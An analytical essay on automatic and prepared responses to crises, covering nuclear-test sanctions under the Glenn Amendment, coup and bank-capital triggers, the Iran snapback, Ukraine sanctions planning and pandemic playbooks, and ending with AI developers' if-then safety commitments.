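The case against high thresholds is that leaders who wait for certainty often act too late. Copple argued this about Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, and UN forces in Korea lost eleven days after a correct warning. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 may make scepticism look better than it is, because the doubters were right each time and there was no real attack to show how many of them would have doubted for too long.

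An organisation can also try too hard to avoid missing a threat. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective was "not to miss" enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. Officers who are held responsible only for misses have good reason to report every suspicious sign. By the autumn of 1983, senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, that a NATO exercise might be cover for a first strike.

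The threshold formula compares responding now with never responding. If a second detector will soon report, leaders can also wait for it, but they must then consider how much the delay would reduce the benefit of responding. In the worked example, the mild response is worth about 0.17 on average at the first alarm. Waiting for the second alarm raises this to about 0.25 if the delay does no harm, because leaders avoid responding to nearly all the false alarms. Waiting is worse if the delay would destroy more than about a third of the benefit. A bomber crew with only a few minutes to get away should therefore start its engines at the first credible alarm, while a town with a day's warning of a flood has time to check a second gauge.

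## Laws that trigger a response automatically

A legislature can use a statute to require a response to an event, even if the officials in office at the time disagree. Strategic Air Command was free to change its duty officer's instructions after the false alarms of 1980, but officials bound by a statute need another statute to avoid the required response. The United States has passed such laws for nuclear tests, military coups and failing banks. The best-documented case is the Glenn Amendment, which required sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests of May 1998.

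### What the Glenn Amendment requires

John Glenn, a senator from Ohio, wrote the first version of the law in 1977, three years after India's first nuclear explosion. It let the president waive the penalties in the national interest. Congress removed that power in 1981, when the Reagan administration was planning to resume aid to Pakistan. *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth* (Rydell, 1999), whose author worked for Glenn, gives the Senate vote as 51 to 45. Glenn later explained that earlier administrations had been "sort of wishy-washy on sanctions". In 1994 Congress stiffened the penalties and moved them to section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act.

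The law applies when the president determines that a "non-nuclear-weapon state" has received or detonated a nuclear explosive device. *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001), a legal analysis for Congress, sets out both definitions. A non-nuclear-weapon state is any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so India and Pakistan remain in this category however many weapons they build. A device counts if it was designed to release an amount of nuclear energy greater than the energy from exploding a pound of TNT. After making this determination, the president must report it to Congress and impose seven penalties "forthwith".

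The president cannot choose among the penalties. He can postpone them once, for up to 30 days of congressional session, by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security. After he certifies this, the Senate can use a faster procedure to consider a resolution that would let him waive them. The law has no provision for ending sanctions once they are in force, either on a set date or when the offending country meets certain conditions. Grimmett concludes that only a new act of Congress could lift them, and the State Department took the same view. Another section of the 1994 act, on people who finance nuclear proliferation, does let the president end sanctions after 12 months if he makes certain findings.

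The table shows how the seven penalties worked in 1998, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*.

| Penalty | In practice |
|---|---|
| End foreign aid, except food and humanitarian aid | India lost $12 million in aid and $9 million in housing loan guarantees; Pakistan had little left to lose |
| End arms sales and export licences for arms | India had expected about $7 million of licensed items that year |
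| End military financing | Neither country was receiving any |
| Deny government credit and guarantees | The Export-Import Bank halted $500 million of projects in India |
| Oppose loans by international institutions | The World Bank postponed about $1 billion of loans to India |
| Forbid American banks to lend to the government | The administration never issued the order |
| Forbid exports of specified goods and technology | Automatic refusals covered about $7 million of $5.2 billion in yearly exports to the two countries |

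### From the tests to the waivers

India tested three devices on 11 May 1998, surprising American intelligence. US officials told the Indian government that it could avoid sanctions by renouncing further tests and the deployment of nuclear weapons. On 13 May India tested two more devices, and President Clinton issued his determination the same day. He then sent a delegation to persuade Pakistan not to respond with its own tests. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May, when Clinton issued a second determination. He did not use the 30-day delay in either case, and so gave up the fast route to a waiver.

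Congress made its first exception within two months. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat and bought almost all its American wheat using US government guarantees. The Glenn Amendment exempted food from several of its penalties but not from the ban on government credit, and Pakistan was about to hold a wheat auction. On 9 July the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credits for a year. The bill would also have let the president waive other sanctions, but its sponsors dropped that provision when Glenn threatened a filibuster. Clinton signed the bill on 14 July, the auction closed the next day, and American farmers won the contract. Robert Hathaway's essay *Confrontation and Retreat*, published by the Arms Control Association, notes that House members hardly mentioned nuclear proliferation in their debate.

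On 15 July the Senate adopted a broader measure by Sam Brownback of Kansas. It became law on 21 October and let the president waive most of the economic sanctions, but not the military ones, for a year. Clinton announced on 7 November that he would use the waiver. A second Brownback amendment, enacted on 25 October 1999, let the president waive all the Glenn sanctions on India and Pakistan indefinitely, as well as older restrictions on Pakistan. Clinton used this power only in part. President George W. Bush waived all the remaining sanctions on 22 September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help against terrorism after the 11 September attacks.

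### How much time the law saved

In both cases the president made his determination within two days of the first test. By contrast, when India used American nuclear materials in its 1974 explosion, the United States "did nothing, absolutely nothing", as Glenn put it.

But Japan, which the Glenn Amendment did not bind, announced on 14 May 1998 that it was suspending aid loans to India worth nearly $1 billion. Governments can evidently act this quickly without a trigger if they are angry enough. The American law mainly made it much more likely that the United States would respond at all.

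The law also settled only that there would be sanctions. No president had used it before, and nobody had written regulations for it. Terms such as "country" and "humanitarian assistance" were undefined, so officials had to decide, for example, whether a ban on lending to the Indian government covered a state-owned bank. The administration took until 18 June to announce how it would apply the penalties. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, officials had begun refusing licences for some sensitive exports in May, but the department did not add the new rules to its regulations until 19 November. American banks waited six months for an order that was never issued, and meanwhile decided for themselves what the law required.

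The Glenn Amendment cut decision time to almost nothing, but execution still took a long time. Officials could have shortened execution by drafting the regulations before any country tested a nuclear bomb. Governments can also prepare sanctions without promising to impose them, as Western governments did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

A trigger that depends on a determination does not guarantee a quick decision. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but President Bush did not issue his determination under the Glenn Amendment until 7 December.

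### Deterrence and cost

Glenn wanted above all to prevent nuclear tests, and he admitted that the sanctions "did fail in their primary purpose". Rydell defends them by pointing out that people also break the laws against murder. Only two countries had defied the American law in the 18 years since Congress made the penalties mandatory. Rydell also quotes Ramaswamy Venkataraman, a former president of India, who said that India prepared tests in 1983 and 1995 but shelved both because of international pressure.

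This is good evidence that outside pressure delayed India's tests, but weaker evidence that the Glenn Amendment did, because the amendment was only one source of that pressure. In 1995 the United States detected the preparations and protested before India could test. In 1998 it did not detect them, so its diplomats had no chance to remind India of the sanctions. The threat of sanctions may even have made the tests more popular. Lavoy, a Pentagon official, thought that defying it spurred nationalist fervour in India and Pakistan.

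The sanctions also cost India fairly little. The U.S. International Trade Commission used a model of world trade to estimate that reimposing the U.S. sanctions would cost India $320 million, Pakistan $57 million and the United States itself $161 million. The figure for India is less than a tenth of one per cent of its national income at the time. India's government put the country's loss in 1998 higher, at about $1.5 billion.

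*The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) found larger effects on capital flows. Net inflows to India between April and June 1998 were $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, or about 1% of national income. The sanctions explain only part of the drop, and India made up the loss by selling bonds to Indians abroad.

Pakistan could not do the same, because it was relying on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan that the United States and its allies held up. Its foreign currency reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November, and its government cut its growth forecast for the year to June 1999 from 6% to 3.1%.

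The two studies differ partly because the Commission modelled only American measures, while Morrow and Carriere include pressure from allies and investors' alarm. Pakistan also made things worse by freezing foreign currency accounts on the day of its first tests. According to both studies, nobody can fully separate these causes.

The delayed IMF loan did Pakistan the most harm, but the Glenn Amendment could not have caused the delay by itself. It only required the United States to oppose such loans, and the United States held less than 18% of the votes in the IMF and the World Bank. The amendment could not make other governments' opposition automatic, so American diplomats had to persuade them. On 12 June, the Group of Eight leading economies agreed to oppose non-humanitarian loans.

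### Room to bargain

Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, complained that the law was "all sticks and no carrot". A president who cannot lift a sanction has little to offer in return for a concession. Brookings' *Our Misguided South Asia Nuclear Policy* argued that indefinite sanctions would damage other American interests in the region for the sake of unrealistic nuclear aims.

Bargaining became easier once Congress let the president waive the sanctions. In September 1998 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan told the United Nations that they were prepared to join the treaty banning nuclear tests. In November Clinton eased sanctions because both countries had promised not to test again and had taken steps towards tighter export controls. *Feasible deals with India and Pakistan after the nuclear tests* reports that within six months the US government had effectively suspended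 the sanctions while it negotiated. Rydell credits the sanctions with the two countries' new interest in the treaty, but neither has signed it. When they showed that interest, they had already seen the Senate vote 98 to 0 for an exception, so they could expect more relief if they waited.

An early draft of the second Brownback amendment would have suspended the sanctions for five years without requiring anything in return. The State Department preferred the final version, which let the president waive the sanctions if and when he chose, so he could still ask for something in exchange.

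Rydell answers that presidents had plenty of flexibility in the 1980s. Congress authorised waivers for Pakistan eight times after 1980 and the United States gave it more than $5 billion in aid, but Pakistan developed its bomb anyway. He is right that flexibility alone did not win restraint. But the Glenn Amendment made a credible threat of punishment without promising relief, and a penalty that stays whatever the other side does gives it no reason to change course. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, finds that mandatory penalties made American threats more credible from the 1970s, but that the United States later weakened its position by punishing adversaries that had taken steps to limit their nuclear programmes.

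### Binding oneself and getting out

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, shows that it will fight. In a passage that Morrow and Carriere quote, he wrote that "one must threaten that he will act, not that he may act". If the threatener keeps the choice, an opponent will ask whether punishment would still be worthwhile after the event, and often it would not be. Sanctions imposed after a nuclear test, for example, lost American farmers their wheat sales and could not undo the test.

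Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not protect any houses there. But if people build them anyway, the government's best choice is to build dams and levees. People foresee this and build. The announcement is sensible when the government makes it, but keeping to it later would be foolish, so nobody believes it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Congress faced it in July 1998, when the tests were over and it still had to decide whether American farmers should lose a sale.

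Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that officials cannot easily change. But a strict rule also binds them in unforeseen circumstances, as in September 2001, when the United States suddenly needed Pakistan's help. An escape clause would let officials depart from the rule if they accepted some burden, such as explaining the decision publicly, holding a vote or compensating those harmed by the broken promise.

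Suppose a government threatens to punish a nuclear test. It would lose *c* by punishing, and it will learn the value of *c* only after the test. That value is 2 with a probability of 60%, 4 with 30% and 20 with 10%. The government would lose *k* by using the waiver, so it waives the punishment whenever *c* > *k*. The other country would gain 7 from testing and lose 10 if punished, so it refrains only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 70%.

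| Rule | Government punishes if *c* is | Chance of punishment | Average cost to the government after a test | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiver | 2, 4 or 20 | 100% | 4.4 | Yes |
| Waiver costing 5 | 2 or 4 | 90% | 2.9 | Yes |
| Waiver costing 3 | 2 | 60% | 2.4 | No |
| Free waiver | Never | 0% | 0 | No |

If the government incurs a penalty of 5 for using a waiver, the law deters a test as well as it would with no waiver, and the government can avoid the worst outcome if the other country tests anyway. A penalty of 3 is too low, because the government would use the waiver in four cases out of ten.

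In practice, it is hard to set how difficult a waiver should be to obtain. Morrow and Carriere want to keep the Glenn Amendment automatic and allow waivers, if at all, only through a new act of Congress. That requirement may not make waivers difficult, since Congress passed such an act in under two months when farmers asked for it. Markets also respond to the prospect of a waiver. Share prices in Karachi rose by almost 7% on the day after the Senate adopted the first Brownback amendment, three months before the measure became law.

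Legislators sometimes want an automatic response to be easy to avoid. Hathaway points out that by including a presidential waiver, they can look tough and leave the president to take the blame for what follows. Avoiding a response is even easier for an organisation that can rewrite its own promise, as AI developers have done with some of their if-then commitments.

### Certifying and declining to determine

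Officials can also avoid a response by not making the finding that triggers it. Under the Glenn Amendment, for example, aid continues unless the president signs a finding. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 was meant to make this harder. It barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

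Presidents signed the certification every year through October 1989, although Pakistan probably acquired the ability to make a nuclear weapon during the 1980s. The word "possess" left them room to do so, since Pakistani officials distinguished between having a bomb and having its parts. The United States also needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Soviet troops left in February 1989, and in October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify. The end of the Afghan war meant the United States had much less to lose by admitting how far Pakistan had got, but it may not be the whole explanation, because American intelligence had by then seen signs of further progress towards a bomb.

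The cut-off left Pakistan without 28 F-16 fighters it had partly paid for. In 1998, the United States agreed to a settlement worth $465 million.

Congress renews a provision in its yearly aid laws that cuts off most assistance to a government after a military coup against an elected leader. The United States applied it to Pakistan after General Pervez Musharraf took power on 12 October 1999. Other laws had already stopped most American aid by then. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001) reports that Congress voted on 17 October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, to let the president waive the provision.

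Much more was at stake in Egypt, which was receiving about $1.5 billion a year from the United States, most of it for the armed forces. On 3 July 2013 the army removed Mohamed Morsi, whom Egyptians had elected president a year earlier. Later that month the Obama administration said that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that deciding would not be in the national interest. It never decided the question. In October it chose to hold back some fighter jets, tanks, helicopters and missiles, and $260 million in cash. It released the weapons in 2015.

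The administration had reasons for this, including Egypt's peace treaty with Israel and American influence over the Egyptian army. But a response that Congress had meant to be certain became an ordinary policy decision. Obama only had to say nothing, which was easier than signing a doubtful statement every year, as presidents had to do under the Pressler Amendment. Congress could have made silence harder by setting a deadline for the determination or giving the task to an independent body.

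### The UN snapback on Iran

The UN Security Council used the power of silence deliberately when it designed the "snapback" of sanctions on Iran. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the UN's sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted that month, therefore reversed the question on which it would vote:

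1. A country taking part in the agreement notifies the Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep it.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the relief.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a participating state reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member, which can normally use its veto to block sanctions, could therefore use it to restore them. The power to start this process would lapse in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

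The United States was the first to try the procedure, in August 2020. It had left the agreement in 2018 but argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council took no action. Washington declared in September that the sanctions were back, and almost every other government ignored the declaration. Opponents could not veto the return of sanctions under the procedure, so they disputed whether the United States had the right to start it.

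Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the agreement, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Iran had been enriching uranium far beyond the agreed limit for years, and it had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to put off the deadline by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium, but they judged that Iran did not do enough.

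On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief won four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the matter also won only four. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the notice.

The reversed vote was decisive because Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions, even if the same majority had provided the nine votes needed to pass them. The design also left more room to bargain than the Glenn Amendment did, because it gave Iran a fixed period to make an offer and the Council a way to accept it.

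The snapback worked less well as a deterrent. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. By then the United States had restored its own sanctions, which hurt Iran more than the UN's did, so Iran had already suffered much of the punishment for breaking the agreement while it was still complying. Enforcement was a separate problem. Russia and China declared the restored UN sanctions invalid, and no voting rule can make a government enforce sanctions it rejects.

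### Banks that run short of capital

Bank failures are common enough for auditors to measure how well a trigger works, whereas nuclear tests and coups are rare and provide few cases. In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, which helped push the cost to taxpayers above $100 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action.

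The rule depends on a bank's capital, the bank's own funds that absorb losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. As its capital shrinks, a bank moves down through five categories, from "well capitalized" to "critically undercapitalized". A bank that falls below the minimum has to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, limit its growth and stop most payments to shareholders. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to place it under outside control. They can take another course if they document why it would work better.

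A 2011 GAO report found that most banks that fell into the rule's lower capital categories during the financial crisis failed or remained in trouble. Banks that failed after going through the rule's process cost the deposit insurance fund about as much, relative to their size, as banks that failed without it. The GAO attributed this to the use of capital as the indicator, because capital falls only when a bank records its losses, often long after it has made the bad loans. Poor ratings from bank examiners and heavy lending on commercial property gave earlier warning, and the GAO recommended adding triggers of that kind.

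This comparison leaves out any banks that stayed above the line because they knew regulators would have to act if they crossed it. The two groups of failed banks may also have differed in other ways. Even so, the finding is strong evidence that a compulsory response achieves little if the indicator that triggers it moves too late.

The same thing happened at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, but its regulatory capital did not reflect most of that loss. It still counted as well capitalized when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed it the next morning, before the rule had required them to do anything.

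## Prepared plans that leave the choice open

Regulators could close Silicon Valley Bank in a morning because the deposit insurer already had staff and procedures for taking over a failed bank. A contingency plan of this kind saves time but still lets officials decide whether to use it.

### The work a plan saves

Before a leader can sign a sanctions order, officials have to choose the banks and goods to target, and lawyers have to draft the text and check that existing law permits it. Several ministries have to agree, and so do allies whose companies might otherwise take over the lost business. If drafting and legal review take a week, the ministries another week and the allies a month, doing all this beforehand saves about six weeks. Leaders may still take hours or months to decide whether to go ahead.

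People who doubt a warning also find it easier to help plan a response than to promise one. Drafting a response to an invasion commits nobody to using it, so an official who thinks the invasion will never happen has little reason to refuse to help.

### Preparing for an invasion of Ukraine

In April 2021 Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine. The build-up turned out to be a feint, but American officials began talking to Britain, France and Germany about preparing for a real attack, according to a Washington Post column excerpted in HotAir's *The secret planning that kept the White House a step ahead* (2022). Germany pledged in advance to drop Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline for Russian gas, if Russia invaded. It halted approval of the pipeline on 22 February 2022, the day after Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine.

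When the troops gathered again in November 2021, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, asked Alexander Bick of the National Security Council staff to lead a planning group called the Tiger Team. HotAir's *Inside the White House preparations for a Russian invasion* (2022), another extract from the Post, lists members from the departments of Defense, State, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security and from the foreign aid agency. They planned for scenarios ranging from a limited land grab to the occupation of the whole country. One official explained that the planners didn't have to know what Russia was going to do.

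The team held two exercises lasting several hours, one with cabinet members, and wrote a playbook of possible responses for the first two weeks of an invasion, according to a Post extract in Political Wire's *White House Prepares Possible Response to Russia* (2022). Hoffman's *War in Ukraine* (2025), which reviews Bick's own account, reports that the staff proposed the team after poor planning for the withdrawal from Kabul that summer, and that its members worked on the problem full time. Bick thought this let them develop ideas that "otherwise would have languished" while agency heads dealt with more immediate demands.

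Other senior American officials negotiated sanctions with the EU and its member governments, spending 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls between November and the invasion, according to the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022). Many of the Europeans on these calls did not expect a war. Sullivan later said they were convinced that an invasion "simply made no sense" (Taipei Times, 2026).

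The hardest talks were about export controls, because European governments would have to tell their own companies to give up several billion dollars a year in Russian sales. *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* (Boak, 2022) describes meetings of up to six hours in Brussels, Paris, London and Berlin. When talks stalled, the American negotiators put their commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on the phone. All the allies agreed before Russia attacked.

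Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. More than 30 countries joined in sanctions within hours, according to KION. The table lists the dates of the main financial and trade measures that followed. The dates for the American bond and banking rules come from the Federal Register (2022).

| Measure | Position before the invasion | Announced | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on trading new Russian government bonds | Already ordered | 22 February | 1 March |
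| US ban on correspondent accounts for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Prepared | 24 February | 26 March |
| US export controls on chips and other technology | Agreed with allies | 24 February | 24 February |
| Removal of some banks from SWIFT, the network for payment messages | Under discussion | 26 February | 12 March |
| Freeze of the Russian central bank's reserves | Not agreed | 26 February | 28 February |

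American banks had a month to close Sberbank's accounts, so even a fully prepared measure could take effect slowly.

In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, sanctions came in smaller steps. President Obama signed three executive orders that March, and more followed over several years, according to JD Supra. The United States and the EU did not restrict lending to large Russian banks and energy companies until July, and the EU acted only after a missile fired from separatist territory brought down a Malaysian airliner.

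Planning accounts for only part of the difference. Russia took Crimea with unmarked soldiers and little fighting, whereas in 2022 Europeans saw tanks heading for Kyiv. Officials also had legal tools and contacts built up since 2014. But outrage alone could not have led the allies to agree on a common list of banned technology in a day, because negotiating it had taken them weeks.

### The reserves nobody had agreed to freeze

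Russia's central bank held more than $630 billion, about half of it in dollars, euros and pounds. Western governments could block that half by ordering their banks not to release it. This was the most powerful sanction available, and the allies agreed on it only after the invasion.

Accounts differ on how far anyone had planned the freeze. The Japan Times (2023) reports that Sullivan's team had a plan and kept it secret in case Russian intelligence found out. Officials told Boak that they did not show it to allies at first, because Russia might have moved the money. According to the Financial Times, however, the freeze had not been a priority before the war. Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent Washington a written proposal a few hours after the invasion, and Mario Draghi, the Italian prime minister, pressed for the freeze at an EU summit that night. Fishman, who has written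 a book on economic warfare, says the idea had never had "thorough vetting on either side of the Atlantic". The accounts are compatible if a few people in Washington had worked out the idea but neither the Treasury nor the allies had approved it.

Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, worried that a freeze would make other countries wary of holding dollars. She was still going through the details on Saturday 26 February, and agreed after a call from Draghi. The allies announced the freeze at 5pm in Washington, less than three days after the invasion began. British officials had 33 hours to prepare their part before London's markets opened on Monday.

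Although the freeze was not part of the agreed package, the winter's work contributed to the speed because the officials involved had been talking to one another for months. Political Wire's *Secret Planning Kept White House a Step Ahead of Russia* (2022) carries a column that applies Eisenhower's 1957 remark to the whole effort: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything."

Fishman argues that the allies lost a chance to prevent the war by agreeing on sanctions so late. Biden had threatened "the most severe sanctions that have ever been imposed", but the allies had not decided what that meant, and Putin took the vagueness for weakness. However, the freeze on Russia's central bank reserves seemed to depend on surprise. If a law had made the sanctions automatic, Putin would have known what to expect, but he would also have known which assets to move.

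It is uncertain how much Russia could have protected by moving its reserves. Wally Adeyemo, Yellen's deputy, told the Financial Times that Russia "really couldn't find another convertible currency" once the allies acted together. If so, announcing the threat would have done less harm than the allies feared. Putin might still have invaded despite the threat. In a speech published by Brookings (2024), a Biden administration official said Putin was probably set on invading long before February 2022.

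The preparations were weakest for a long war. American intelligence foresaw the invasion but expected Russia to win quickly, and the playbook covered only the first two weeks. Hoffman reports the defence scholar Kori Schake's complaint that Washington later refused Ukraine advanced weapons, then sent them months or even years after they would have been most useful. The allies also took almost ten months to cap the price of Russian oil. Fishman puts Russia's oil export earnings in 2022 at $220 billion, nearly as much as the allies had frozen.

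### Pandemic plans in the United States and Britain

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Obama's National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous diseases, including new coronaviruses. It divided a crisis into four colour-coded stages, from normal operations to a declared public health emergency. For each stage, it listed questions for officials to answer, decisions for them to make and the agencies responsible. Early on, for instance, officials were to check whether health workers had enough protective equipment and consider whether to ask Congress for emergency money.

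Obama's staff told the incoming Trump administration about the playbook in 2017, but it was never adopted as policy. In 2018 the White House broke up the office for global health security and moved its work into a larger directorate. The administration declared a public health emergency over Covid-19 on 31 January 2020, but did not ask Congress for emergency money until 24 February. It first used its wartime production powers to order ventilators on 27 March. Trump's officials said the playbook was out of date and that newer plans had replaced it. They may have been right, but the administration did not order the equipment in February under the newer plans either.

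When Covid-19 arrived, the British government's only pandemic strategy was a 2011 plan for influenza, which officials knew well. In its worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die. The strategy assumed that stopping a new flu virus from spreading would almost certainly be impossible, so it concentrated on treating the sick with stockpiled antiviral drugs, preparing for large numbers of deaths and vaccinating people once a vaccine existed. The antivirals did not work against Covid-19, and the strategy contained no plan for a national lockdown or mass contact tracing. The public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic and virtually abandoned its strategy at the start.

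Britain had also rehearsed in October 2016, when about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic. Officials had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations by June 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. As a result of the exercise, however, officials had drafted an emergency bill for a flu pandemic. They adapted it for Covid-19, and Parliament passed it within six days in March 2020.

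### What a week's delay cost

The inquiry published its findings on the government's decisions in November 2025. It called February 2020 "a lost month", in which Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of the emergency committee Cobra, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). On 16 March ministers advised people to avoid social contact and to isolate if anyone in their household was ill. They ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

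The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report* estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. The inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown was wrong. It found that by 23 March the governments of the UK had no choice but to lock down, though this was "through their own acts and omissions". The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if they had introduced the advisory measures sooner, when there were fewer cases.

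The estimate comes from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that the 23,000 figure is modelled and depends on how people would have behaved without an order. Simon Wood, a statistician, has estimated from death records that infections were already falling before 23 March. If so, the legal order added less than the model implies, and the advice and voluntary changes of the previous week did more. That would weaken the case for an earlier lockdown but not for acting earlier. Infections were doubling every few days in early March, so the same advice given sooner would have reached people when far fewer of them were infected.

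### Orders waiting for a signature

Presidential emergency action documents are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that have been drafted in full for American presidents and need only a signature. Officials began writing them under Eisenhower so that the government could act at once after a nuclear attack. Justice Department budget papers from the late 2010s mention more than 50. The government keeps them secret, and there is no public record of a president signing one.

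Old memos give some idea of the contents. Drafts from the early Cold War would have let the president impose martial law, censor the news and detain people the government considered dangerous. Records that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, obtained in 2022 show that George W. Bush's officials reviewed documents on controlling communications networks and restricting passport use.

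Critics object that neither Congress nor the courts can examine a secretly drafted order until a president has signed it, when frightened legislators are least likely to resist. The draft may also rest on a reading of the law that nobody outside the executive branch has challenged. Defenders can answer that lawyers review a text more carefully in a quiet year than on the night of an attack, and that an enemy should not know how the government plans to survive one. The need for secrecy is a reason to keep operational details from the public, but a weak reason to keep the legal arguments from members of Congress who are cleared to read secrets. In 2020 Senator Edward Markey proposed a law requiring presidents to show Congress the documents, but it did not pass. British ministers, by contrast, had to put their prepared pandemic bill before Parliament, which had little time to study it.

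### Why leaders use some plans and not others

Four conditions help explain why the Ukraine playbook shaped what governments did and the two pandemic plans largely did not.

| Condition | Ukraine playbook | US pandemic playbook | UK influenza strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone responsible for it when the crisis came | Yes, the Tiger Team | No clear owner | Yes, the health department |
| Rehearsal | Two exercises, just before the invasion | A pandemic session for incoming officials in January 2017, many of whom had left by 2020 | A large exercise in 2016, with most recommendations unfinished |
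| Fit to the event | Good for two weeks, poor for a long war | Good | Poor |
| Leaders who knew it | Yes, cabinet members had practised with it | Few | Some, but it offered them little |

The American pandemic playbook suited the event, but nobody was responsible for it. In Britain, a department was responsible for the pandemic strategy and had rehearsed it, but the strategy was written for the wrong disease. Neither a good plan nor a diligent department is enough by itself. South Korea had revised its arrangements after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and in December 2019 its disease control agency practised responding to an unknown coronavirus. The country approved its first commercial Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020.

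The comparison somewhat favors the Tiger Team, which had three months' warning of one particular event and whose planners were still in their jobs when it came. A pandemic plan may go unused for ten years, through several changes of government, and someone has to keep revising it and teaching it to new ministers who have more urgent things to do.

*American Crisis Management for a New Era*, by Stares and Ladnier, argues that the United States is poor at planning for foreign policy crises. The armed forces have permanent planners and routinely record lessons, but the State Department and the National Security Council generally do not, and their planning efforts rarely outlive the administration that starts them. Stares and Ladnier have written a checklist for the first hours and days of a crisis, along with playbooks for four recurring kinds of crisis, including coups and blocked shipping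 routes. They insist that these "are not scripts". Officials would still choose the response, but they would start with a list of options and the agencies and legal powers each requires.

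## AI developers' if-then commitments in practice

Some companies that build the most capable AI models have made if-then commitments, promising particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular capability. Holden Karnofsky helped develop this idea in 2023 and described it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version, a developer delays releasing the model, or building more capable ones, until the safeguards are ready.

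### Tripwire, test, safeguard and pause

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment has four parts:

1. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
2. A test shows whether a model has this ability or is close to it.
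3. The safeguards ensure that a determined user reliably fails to get such advice, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
4. A developer without these safeguards does not release or even store such a model. In practice it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

The test is the hardest part of an if-then commitment. Ideally, researchers would compare ordinary people trying to make a weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody could safely run that experiment. Developers can substitute a harmless pathogen, though that is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were therefore simple sets of questions, much easier than advising a real weapon-maker. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a useful adviser, but even one that does well may not be. Karnofsky suggested that developers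 leave a buffer by acting when tests show that the tripwire is near.

He thought the idea could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Those who expect the capability soon get a promise of protection, while those who think it will never arrive expect the promise to require little beyond testing.

By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would have one by early 2025. The table shows the three frameworks as Karnofsky described them in 2024.

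| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories | Low, medium, high and critical risk in four categories | Critical Capability Levels |
| Safeguards | Stricter security and limits on misuse at each level | Enough to bring a model down to medium risk before release | Chosen case by case |
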